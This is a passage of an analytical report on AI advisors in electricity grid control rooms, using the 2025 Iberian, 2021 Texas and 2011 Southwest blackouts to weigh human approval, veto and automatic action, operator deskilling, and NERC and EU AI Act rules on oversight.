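At 12:03, power began to swing across the Iberian grid about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces this oscillation to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. It lasted almost five minutes, and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network fluctuated by up to 30 kV. Operators reconnected lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW and changed the settings of a direct-current link to France. They also disconnected some shunt reactors to raise the average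 voltage, which the oscillation had lowered.

The same oscillation returned at 12:16, and operators disconnected more reactors. At 12:19 a slower one began, with distant parts of the European grid swinging against each other once every five seconds. This time the operators reduced exports to France to 1,000 MW, down from 2,300 MW before the trouble started, and cut exports to Portugal by 545 MW.

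By 12:22 the measures had damped the oscillations, but the extra lines and lighter flows pushed the voltage up. The export cuts also reduced output mostly at solar plants in the south, and because these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, they now absorbed less of it. Operators who had just been correcting low voltage now faced high voltage, with many of their reactors switched off.

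*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Contingency analysis commonly runs every five to 15 minutes, so operators working at that pace would take about 12 actions between results even if it ran every five minutes. An AI advisor that depended on the same results would be planning with outdated information about the grid.

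### Whether anyone could have acted earlier

Red Eléctrica's operators began to reconnect reactors at 12:22, when the voltage was rising but still within limits. They also looked for another conventional power plant that could regulate voltage in the south. They chose a gas plant that needed an hour and a half to start, and scheduled it for 14:00. To have that plant running by 12:30, they would have had to order it by 11:00.

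EPRI thinks the operators had reason to do something like this. It notes that high voltage had already disconnected some large customers' equipment around 10:30, and that operators did not then move the grid into a more cautious state. It also asks why they didn't use hydroelectric plants, which can start quickly. In recorded calls with the local distribution company, operators mentioned a shortage of plants able to control voltage in the south. They said the market's dispatch order, which puts the cheapest plants first, was an obstacle to getting more. It isn't clear from the recordings whether they believed they had the authority to depart from that order.

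Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing significant happened before noon and that there was no sign then of what followed. Both this account and EPRI's come from interested parties, since Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review. The panel dated the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, so there was something to notice. But it is much harder to show that an operator or an AI advisor could have recognised them as signs of a collapse two hours later.

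Operators also had poor information. They had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reported. They also couldn't see most small solar installations. Around 12:22 demand appeared to rise by about 845 MW, and Red Eléctrica later attributed nearly 700 MW of this to small plants, including rooftop panels, that had reduced their output or disconnected. An AI advisor with the same measurements couldn't have seen those plants either.

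### The last 84 seconds

At 12:32 the voltage was below 420 kV and about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. Then large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW in less than a minute and absorbed less reactive power as a result. The voltage rose until equipment began disconnecting to prevent damage.

| Time | Event | Seconds before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many substations | 84 |
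| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation | 27 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 8 |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces | 7 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 5 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 3 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, fails | 0 |

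Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants. After the Granada trip, no arrangement that waited for a person could have worked. More inertia would not have given the operators enough time either. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia.

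The 57 seconds before the Granada trip are a closer case. Suppose an advisor needed 15 seconds to distinguish a lasting rise from another fluctuation and five to calculate which reactors to connect, the operator took 30 seconds to read and approve the plan, and switching took ten. That would total 60 seconds, three more than were available. These timings are guesses, and an operator already watching the right display might have been quicker. But the panel found that the remaining reactors stayed off because manual switching took too long.

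An alarm set at the legal voltage limit might have come too late to help, because the first plants could have been disconnecting by the time an operator read it. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to operate at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, and some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV.

### Recommendations on automatic control, and Red Eléctrica's reply

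The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. According to Power Magazine's summary, the panel recommended that generators respond to voltage itself instead of absorbing reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, and that grid companies control shunt reactors automatically. The panel's wording on reactors appears more cautious. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel wants approaches to automatic activation analysed in detail, with a common European approach "where appropriate". The panel also recommended that emergency schemes detect and react to fast voltage changes. All its recommendations are voluntary.

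In France, RTE already has automatic switching on about half of its reactors and similar devices, according to EPRI, but the settings are hard to choose. During the oscillations of 28 April, a controller that reacted within a second might have connected reactors at each peak and disconnected them at each trough. A ten-second delay would have covered two full swings of the slower oscillation and still left time to act during the 57-second rise.

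Red Eléctrica rejects the criticism. Its response to the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026), says that the company "did not fail" and that the panel identified no breach on its part. It argues that at least nine power plants or groups of plants disconnected when they shouldn't have, while the voltage on the transmission network was within limits. The company calls this at least an "N-9" event, well beyond what N-1 security covers. It also blames conventional power plants for absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. It cites simulations by panel members from outside the company in which the blackout would not have happened if the plants had absorbed more.

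Red Eléctrica (2025) said that the reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that generators were required to provide, because reactors can only be switched on or off. A year after the blackout, in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), Red Eléctrica repeated that it was not at fault and pointed to a new voltage control service already in operation. The Spanish regulator, CNMC, has also opened sanction proceedings in the dispute. Redeia (2026), the parent company, said in May that Red Eléctrica had submitted its defence.

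The company is right that N-1 rules did not require it to survive nine losses, and that a reactor can't follow a changing voltage as a generator can. But it reads too much into the panel's report when it claims to have been cleared of blame. The panel listed manually operated reactors among the causes and said it was not assigning responsibility to anyone. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists panel members from both Red Eléctrica and CNMC, and their presence may have made a neutral report easier to agree on.

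The reply also offers little support for manual control, because a generator that regulates voltage does so automatically, without an operator's approval. Much of the dispute is therefore about whose automatic equipment should have responded in the last minute.

However, speed alone would not have been enough. The protection that disconnected the power plants was also automatic, and at some plants it acted at too low a voltage or without the delay needed to let a brief peak pass. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. EPRI warns that disconnecting customers can make excess voltage worse.

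### Texas, where operators acted in time

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power plants in Texas faster than ERCOT could replace them, and the grid's frequency fell. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reconstructs the decisions almost minute by minute.

ERCOT's operators declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m., as reserves ran short, and called on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand. At 1:20 they ordered the night's first load shedding. Frequency recovered to 60 hertz within six minutes, then fell again as more plants failed.

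| Time of order | Frequency (hertz) | Total load shedding ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | Rising, above 59.6 | 10,500 |

At 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer in the protective relays of many power plants. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, and ERCOT's whole grid might have gone dark. Frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54. It climbed back above 59.4 after four minutes and 23 seconds, with four minutes and 37 seconds left on the timer, and was above 60 hertz by 2:02.

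ERCOT's operators had several advantages over Red Eléctrica's. Frequency is a single number, nearly the same across the grid, so they could see the problem at a glance. They needed little diagnosis because load shedding was the remedy whichever plant had failed, and they mainly had to choose how much to shed. The decline took minutes because the plants failed one after another, and no single loss was large compared with total demand of more than 60,000 MW. The operators had also been preparing for over an hour, unlike those in Ohio in 2003, who never ordered load shedding.

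They also had an automatic back-up. At 59.3 hertz, relays would have disconnected about 5% of demand without anyone's approval, and a few did act when frequency was lowest, cutting off about 276 MW. FERC and NERC warn that a full activation could have made frequency overshoot or voltage rise too high, tripping more power plants. The back-up also grew weaker later in the day, because local companies had to disconnect so many customers that they used some of the circuits normally reserved for automatic load shedding.

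According to FERC and NERC, operators usually shed load by hand when frequency or voltage declines slowly, and relays do it when the decline is fast. The decline in Texas was near the boundary between slow and fast. If the last three orders to shed load had each come five minutes later, the timer might well have run out, unless the relays at 59.3 hertz had stopped the fall first. An AI advisor could have helped by projecting the decline, since frequency was falling by 1:35 but the next order came at 1:45.

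The aftermath also shows why grid companies hesitate to let software disconnect customers. Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW that evening. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, some for days, and at least 210 people died, most from causes linked to the outages. Ice damage caused some of the outages, and a collapse of the whole grid would probably have been far worse. But an advisor that ordered this much load shedding by mistake would have done enormous harm.

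### When a review is worth the delay

A review may not be worthwhile even when there is time for one. It prevents some bad plans, but it also blocks some good ones and delays every decision. A simple formula compares the benefit with the harms. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, c the chance that the operator catches it when it is wrong, and f the chance that the operator rejects it when it is right. Let W be the loss from carrying out a wrong plan, R the loss from rejecting a right one, and D the loss from the delay.

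If the software acts without review, the average loss is (1 − p)·W. With a review, it is

(1 − p)·(1 − c)·W + p·f·R + D

Review therefore pays when

(1 − p)·c·W > p·f·R + D

Suppose p = 0.95, c = 0.4, f = 0.05, W = 100 and R = 10, with losses in any convenient unit. The experiments on flight tasks and breast scans suggest 0.4 is plausible for c, but the other numbers are invented. The left side is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2, and the expected loss from rejecting good plans is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.475. Review is therefore worthwhile only while D is below 1.525. If each minute of delay adds 0.5 to D, the operator has about three minutes.

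The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Review pays while D is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.525 |
| The advisor is right 99% of the time | Never pays |
| The operator catches only 10% of wrong plans | 0.025 |
| The operator rejects 20% of right plans | 0.1 |
| A wrong plan costs ten times as much | 19.525 |

A more accurate advisor can make review counterproductive, but only if the company knows how accurate the advisor is. For example, an advisor with a true accuracy of 95% or 99% could make two errors in 100 past cases. For rare emergencies, the company may have no useful record.

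The severity of a mistake matters just as much. If an operator can quickly disconnect a reactor that the software connected by mistake, W might be only 5. The left side is then 0.1, which is less than the harm from rejecting good plans, so review would not be worthwhile even if it took no time. Wrongly shedding thousands of megawatts of load in freezing weather could do thousands of times more harm, which can justify a review of several minutes unless the delay itself threatens a blackout.

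D should include that risk. Suppose a blackout would cost 10,000 and has a one in 10,000 chance of starting in each minute of delay. Each minute of delay then has an expected cost of 1, and the base case allows a review of about a minute and a half. In Spain, the blackout came 27 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped, so D at that point was close to the blackout's full cost.

A longer review also tends to catch more errors. Suppose each minute of delay subtracts 0.3 from the benefit of a review, and an operator catches 15% of wrong plans in one minute, 40% in three and 50% in six. With the other numbers unchanged, the average net benefit per case is -0.025 for a one-minute review, 0.625 for a three-minute review and 0.225 for a six-minute review. A hurried review can therefore be worse than none, and the delay from extending a review can outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

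The formula treats all wrong plans as equally harmful and counts no loss when the operator catches one, though the operator then has to find a better plan while the overload continues. If that adds a loss of 20, the limit on D in the base case falls from 1.525 to 1.125. The formula also uses average losses, and a grid company may reasonably accept a somewhat higher average loss to avoid a small chance of a very large blackout. Finally, it leaves out the practice operators get from reviewing plans, which they may need when the advisor fails.

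### Approval and veto when nobody answers

The same quantities help to choose between approval and veto, which differ when the operator doesn't answer in time. The average loss from an unanswered message is p·R under approval and (1 − p)·W under veto. In the base case, these are 9.5 and 5, so veto is better. If operators miss one message in ten, veto saves an average of 0.45 per recommendation compared with approval.

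More generally, veto is better for unanswered messages when

p / (1 − p) > W / R

An advisor that is right 95% of the time makes 19 good recommendations for every bad one. Carrying out its recommendations unless the operator objects is therefore better than requiring approval, as long as carrying out a bad plan does less than 19 times as much harm as missing a good one. This might hold for moving generation between power plants, but it probably doesn't for load shedding.

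Average accuracy can be misleading, because operators are most likely to miss a message when the grid is in an unusual state, which is also when the advisor is most likely to be wrong. If accuracy falls to 85% at such times, the advisor makes fewer than six good recommendations for every bad one. If a bad plan does ten times as much harm as missing a good one, requiring the operator's approval is then better than acting unless the operator objects.

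A veto window also has to fit within the time available. In the city with two lines, detection, calculation and execution take seven and a half minutes. That leaves up to seven and a half for the operator to object, so a three-minute window fits easily. Operators should still be able to approve the plan at once, because otherwise every good plan is delayed by three minutes.

Under the guesses used earlier, an operator in Spain would have had 27 of the 57 seconds before the first trip to object. The reactors would have started to connect unless somebody objected, which is an advantage over requiring approval. But an operator probably could not have judged the plan in that time, so the arrangement would have been close to letting the software act alone.

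Operators could instead approve actions earlier. At 12:22, with the voltage starting to climb, Red Eléctrica's operators could have authorised software to connect any idle reactor in the south if the voltage nearby stayed above 420 kV for ten seconds. They would have had up to ten minutes to consider this rule and set its limits, and could have withdrawn it if the oscillations returned. Whether the rule would have prevented the blackout depends on how many reactors were still available near the rising voltage and how quickly they could connect.

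## What happens when automation acts unexpectedly or hands control back

Rules that people approve in advance let equipment act within seconds. But years later, the operators on shift may not know that a rule exists, what triggers it or how it will affect the rest of the grid. Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something its user did not expect, or stops doing something the user was relying on.

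The idea of automation surprise comes from airline cockpits. Sarter, Woods and Billings described it in a 1997 chapter, and Woods and Sarter (1998) summarised the evidence from interviews, surveys, incident reports and flight simulators in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. Pilots said they often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A surprise begins when the crew expects the automation to do something other than what it is set to do. This can happen because a pilot entered a wrong setting or because the system changed mode by itself in response to its sensors. Crews generally notice the mismatch when the aircraft behaves oddly, for example by flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that show the automation's status. By then they may have little time to recover.

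Woods and Sarter found that the risk of surprise is greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A handover can also surprise users. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015), a study of pilots' incident reports, included cases in which the automation disconnected.

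### Eleven minutes in the American Southwest

On 8 September 2011, a blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California. FERC and NERC (2012) reconstructed it from control-room records, interviews and simulations.

San Diego imported power by two main routes. One came from Arizona and included the Hassayampa–North Gila line, run by the utility Arizona Public Service (APS). The other was five lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a smaller grid company, lay between the two routes. If the Arizona route failed, some of its power would flow through IID's network. IID's studies had not shown this danger, although a draft study it received from the Mexican grid company had pointed to it.

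The day was hot, and more than 600 MW of generation in Baja California was offline for maintenance. Forty-four minutes before the disturbance began, IID's contingency analysis showed that losing one of two transformers at Coachella Valley would overload the other until its relay disconnected it. The program did not sound an alarm, and the operator had not opened the results page. Seeing the result might not have helped, because IID's practice was to respond only after a failure.

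Meanwhile, an APS technician was isolating equipment at the North Gila substation. The technician wrote the completion time for step 6 on the line for step 8, then went on to step 9, skipping two steps. One of them would have diverted the current away from the switch the technician opened next. The switch arced, and the line tripped.

The table shows how the current on the five San Onofre lines changed. An automatic scheme would disconnect all of them if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps.

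| Time | Event | Current afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:17 | Both Coachella Valley transformers are out | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer trips, and relays start disconnecting 444 MW of customers | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers near Yuma, Arizona, trip | 7,400 |
| 15:37:55 | IID's El Centro–Pilot Knob line trips, after further transformer losses | 8,400 |
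| 15:37:58 | A second automatic scheme trips 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects the S Line, which links IID to San Diego | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The first scheme disconnects the San Onofre lines | 0 |
| 15:38:38 | The last of the isolated area goes dark | 0 |

IID's relay settings left operators almost no time to respond. The Coachella Valley transformers had an emergency rating of 110% of normal, and their relays started counting down to a trip at 127%. Losing the Arizona line pushed both transformers to 130%, and they tripped within 40 seconds. IID's plan for losing them relied on starting gas turbines, which needed about ten minutes. IID had meant to set the relay at Ramon to 120% but had actually set it to 207%, which kept that transformer in service for about four more minutes.

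### What the operators could see

Three seconds after the Arizona line tripped, the current through the Coachella Valley transformers exceeded their meters' range, so IID lost accurate readings. IID's operators also could not see that the Arizona line was out. California ISO (CAISO), which is responsible for San Diego's transmission, could not see the Coachella Valley transformers trip. WECC, the region's reliability coordinator, saw both events but was waiting for APS to restore the Arizona line.

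APS had said that reconnecting the line would take only minutes. But the angle between the voltages at the line's two ends had grown past 60 degrees, the maximum at which a relay would allow reconnection. APS's operators could not see the angle until they had re-energised the line from one end.

CAISO knew that the San Onofre lines were above their normal operating limit and thought it had 30 minutes to correct this. It called on four small generating units, and the fastest needed ten minutes to start. Its alarms covered the operating limit but not the 8,000-amp level that would trigger the separation scheme. FERC and NERC found that no company was monitoring for that level.

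San Diego's utility estimated that it could have shed about 240 MW in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. The scheme's trigger of 8,000 amps corresponded to about 3,100 MW, so shedding 240 MW would have reduced the current by roughly 600 amps. That would have kept the current just below the trigger when the El Centro–Pilot Knob line failed, but the loss of generation in Mexico three seconds later would probably have pushed it over.

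IID's scheme tripped this generation to protect a transformer at El Centro, but the transformer was carrying only 38% of its normal load at the time. IID had since added another transformer there, and FERC and NERC questioned whether the scheme was still needed. In their simulation, the current fell to about 7,730 amps when the scheme disconnected the S Line but left the generation running. IID's grid would still have collapsed, but San Diego would probably have kept its power.

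Southern California Edison, which owned the separation scheme, classed it as a "safety net" against unlikely events and believed it did not have to study the effects. The first time the scheme operated, relays disconnected up to 75% of San Diego's demand within 1.3 seconds, but generators were also tripping and the isolated area collapsed. Both San Onofre reactors also shut down, although they were still connected to the grid to the north.

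All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present in 2011, and nobody, even outside the control rooms, had worked out what the relays and schemes would do together. A pilot confused by an autopilot, by contrast, can usually ask an engineer what it was designed to do. Woods and Sarter describe designers who respond to such events by saying that the system "performed as designed", and the S Line scheme did act at its prescribed settings.

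Bounded delegation therefore requires a grid company to limit each automatic action, simulate how its automatic equipment interacts with its neighbours' equipment, and repeat the simulation when the grid changes. An AI advisor needs the same information. If its model contained IID's transformers but not their relay settings, it could recommend a remedy that takes ten minutes for a problem that would cascade in 40 seconds.

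### Why watching is poor preparation for taking over

The schemes in 2011 acted without handing control to anyone. An AI advisor is more likely to handle routine congestion and hand the operator the cases it cannot solve. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this division of work makes the operator's remaining job harder.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including rare and confusing failures that are hard to specify for the same reasons they are hard for people to solve. Between failures, the operator is supposed to watch the automation. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can monitor the automation instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail, as they did in Ohio in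 2003. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

Skills also fade without use. An experienced process operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting, while a novice tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform more like the novice. Operators also find it harder to recall how to diagnose faults if they rarely need to. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual.

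Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over a process, to get a feel for what it was doing. A grid operator who takes over from an AI advisor during an overload may have less time than that to fix it.

Automation can also hide a problem until it is nearly too late. Suppose the city's voltage is at 97% of nominal and rising demand lowers it by two percentage points every 20 minutes. Whenever the voltage falls to the 95% limit, software switches on a capacitor bank, which raises it back to 97%. With four banks available, the voltage stays between 95% and 97% for 100 minutes. If the software hands over control only when it runs out of banks, the operator takes over a grid that is already at its limit.

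Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check automation that does the job better than they can. If a computer weighs more factors and works faster than a person, the person can't verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A solver can partly check an AI advisor's recommendations, but the operator still has to recognise when the grid model is wrong.

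### Experiments on degrees of automation

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on automation. They ranked automation by degree, which rises when a machine does more of the work at one stage or takes over a later stage, such as choosing actions as well as analysing information.

With higher degrees of automation, people performed better in routine operation and generally had less work to do. But they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as AI advisors do.

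The results support Bainbridge's argument about awareness and takeover. They provide less evidence about fading skills, because the decline may take months or years to show and laboratory experiments are generally short.

Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such results apply to complex workplaces. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind, because behaviour in complex systems emerges from interactions that a simplified task leaves out. Their experiment in nuclear plant control, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), did not find the expected trade-off. Professional operators have training, procedures and colleagues to help them when automation fails, so a grid company should test its own operators with its own advisor rather than assume that the laboratory results will apply in full.

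The effect of automation on awareness also depends on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers using automation were less aware of the situation when they did other tasks, but could be more aware than when driving manually if they were motivated or instructed to look for objects. By analogy, an advisor that frees ten minutes an hour may improve an operator's understanding of the grid if the operator spends that time studying weak points, but reduce it if the grid company fills the time with paperwork.

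### Skill loss among professionals who use AI

Recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

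This is a large drop, but the study compared different patients at different times and had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the centres could explain some of it. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off, in which case a little practice might restore their performance.

AI can also stop people from learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Some participants who used the assistant to understand the material, instead of just getting code from it, did well.

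Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, a grid operator who learns the job with an AI advisor may become good at comparing its plans without learning to devise one.

Svensson found similar concerns in interviews and a questionnaire on power control rooms. Respondents expected automation to make operators' work more passive and cause difficulties during system failures. But they also said the volatile grid had shifted tasks from monitoring to action, which gives today's operators more practice. These are opinions about future work, not measurements of skill, but they come from people who know the job.

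### Preparing operators for a handover

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a process by hand for a short period in every shift. In a grid control room, operators could devise remedial actions without the advisor and check them with the contingency analysis. Britain's grid company hopes to save up to £75 million a year through switching. If it gave up those savings 5% of the time, the practice would cost at most £3.75 million a year. Practising during quiet hours would cost less, but operators would learn less.

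Operators need to practise losing the advisor in the middle of an emergency, as well as receiving wrong advice, and simulators can cover situations that are too dangerous to practise on a live grid. A drill based on the 2011 blackout could trip a major line, freeze the advisor a minute later, and then trigger an automatic scheme that the operators had not been watching. Instructors could measure how quickly operators notice each change and whether they ask for load shedding in time.

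No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody knows about. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, and warned against training people only to follow instructions when their job is to use judgment where the procedures fall short. Operators could practise finding independent measurements, calling neighbouring grid operators and running the grid more cautiously before they understand the whole problem.

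Training takes time that companies may be reluctant to provide. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that new systems required more training time than was available. When training methods improved, commercial pressure led companies to teach the same skills in less time instead of teaching more. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to fix. For example, a drill that always announces the advisor's failure could teach operators to expect a warning.

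The advisor should still give a warning whenever it can. In the capacitor example, an alert when two of the four banks are in use would come an hour before the software runs out of banks. The display should show how many banks remain as well as the voltage, because the voltage still looks normal at that point. In 2011, an alarm set at 80% of the separation scheme's trigger would have sounded when the Coachella Valley transformers tripped, more than nine and a half minutes before the current passed 8,000 amps.

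Warnings can also add to an operator's workload at the worst time. Woods and Sarter point out that trouble increases the need for monitoring and communication just when people have the least attention to spare for a computer. The advisor should therefore put the few facts an operator needs on one screen: what it was trying to do, which actions it has already taken, what it can no longer control and how much time is left. The operator should not have to read a long exchange with a language model to find them.

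Some failures give no warning, so the grid also needs a defined safe state. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that can stop simply and cheaply. Shutting down a grid would cause a blackout, but operators can run it more cautiously. If the advisor for the city with two lines stops working and the operators cannot be sure of relieving an overload within 15 minutes, they could cut imports from 900 MW to 750 MW and start local plants. If a line then failed, they would have up to four hours to respond.

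The company has to prepare this fallback in advance and make sure the local plants can start. It also has to test whether the safe state is actually safe. Edison's separation scheme was meant to limit a disaster, but FERC and NERC's simulations showed that triggering it by mistake could black out San Diego whenever demand was above about 3,500 MW. Demand exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, almost 10% of the year.

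### Whether better automation solves the problem

Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that handovers matter less as the software improves. If an advisor hands back control 50 times a year and operators mishandle 2% of these cases, they mishandle one a year. If a better version hands back control only five times a year, operators who are out of practice could mishandle 10% of cases and still average only one every two years.

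But the remaining handovers are likely to be the hardest. If mishandling one does three times as much damage on average, the expected loss is 50% higher than before. These numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement in the automation could outweigh both effects. A company can find out whether its own expected loss has risen only by recording how often its advisor hands over control, how severe those cases are and how well operators deal with them.

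Handovers are also unlikely to disappear completely. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, a later review of Bainbridge's argument, maintains that no system can be free of failure and that removing operators does not remove human error. The errors in 2011 included a technician's skipped steps and a wrongly set relay.

Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training. If five crews share the handovers in the example, better software reduces the number each crew handles from ten a year to one. Nine simulated handovers a year would replace the lost practice if they were as difficult as the real ones.

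## Who must decide and who answers for it: standards, law and records

A grid company that prepares its operators to take over from an AI advisor must also decide who may overrule the advisor and who is responsible for the result. Reliability standards already cover part of this in North America, and a law on AI will soon add to the existing rules in Europe.

### What North American standards require

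In the United States, NERC's standards become binding when FERC approves them. TOP-001, the main standard on running a transmission grid, requires a grid company to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing Operating Instructions to others. Power plants and local distribution companies must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

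NERC defines an Operating Instruction as a command by the personnel responsible for real-time operation, and explicitly excludes discussions of possible options. An AI advisor's plan is therefore not binding under TOP-001 until an operator orders it. If software sent the plan straight to a power plant, the plant's duty to follow it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or market rules.

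TOP-001 places the duty to act on the company and largely lets the company decide who does what. An older standard, PER-001, expressly required companies to give operating staff the authority to take real-time action, but NERC retired PER-001 in 2017 when it reorganised these standards. TOP-001 still gives operators one explicit power, to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. An operator can use this power to refuse a software update during a storm, and companies would be wise to apply the same rule to AI advisors.

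The emergency standard, EOP-011, requires companies to plan for load shedding that operators control and can carry out in time. The plans must also minimise the use of circuits reserved for automatic load shedding. Using those circuits weakened the automatic back-up in Texas in 2021.

Other standards let equipment act without human approval. PRC-006 governs automatic load shedding when frequency falls. PRC-012 covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions and respond automatically. One such scheme disconnected the S Line in 2011. A reliability coordinator must review each new scheme before it goes into service, and planners must evaluate it again at least every five years.

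These rules already provide a way to delegate limited authority to software that follows fixed rules. They suit a learned policy less well, because reviewers would struggle to list the conditions under which it acts. A company could address this by using fixed rules to limit what the learned policy can do. For example, it might let the software act only when a named line exceeds its emergency rating, and choose only from a list of approved actions.

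NERC also requires companies to staff their real-time positions with certified operators, who pass an examination and maintain their certificates through continuing education. A company therefore can't comply by leaving its control room to software. But the requirement doesn't oblige operators to approve every action, and a certificate doesn't show that its holder can recognise bad advice from a particular program.

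### What "the final input" could mean

A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations says the operator should have "the final input". It distinguishes three modes of operation by how much a person takes part, and warns against human involvement in name only. The American Public Power Association, a trade group, highlighted the paper's account of a rush of new products as the grid becomes more complex.

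White papers aren't binding, and the phrase "final input" can be read in several ways. An operator who has to approve each plan clearly has the final input. An operator with a veto has it only if they respond in time. Under bounded delegation, people give their input months in advance, and they may be engineers who never work a shift.

The warning about nominal involvement applies to approval as well as veto. An operator who receives 50 plans an hour has at most 72 seconds on average to review each. The operator in the Spanish example, with 27 seconds to object to connecting reactors, would be formally in charge of a decision they could not assess. According to a summary by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, a working group that finished its study in 2024 cautioned that less human oversight can also leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect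 operations.

Texas RE (2026), the NERC regional body that monitors compliance with the standards in Texas, continued the discussion by putting examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce their risks on the agenda of a session in March. NERC's May 2026 guideline on large electricity users, which is also voluntary, shows the limits of a final human say, though it concerns a different subject. NERC had observed such users cutting their demand, and causing rapid oscillations, within seconds. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), this leaves operators almost no room to respond in real time.

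Cybersecurity agencies have been more specific about language models. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other partner agencies published four principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Wills presents them to the power industry in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*. The principles are to understand AI, consider carefully whether a given use is justified, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

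The agencies say that people remain responsible for safety and that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. This advice is easy to apply to an agent that would order load shedding by itself, but harder to apply to one that only summarises alarms, because an operator may make the wrong safety decision if the summary omits an important alarm.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

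The EU's 2024 AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that the failure of such a system could endanger lives and noticeably disrupt social and economic life.

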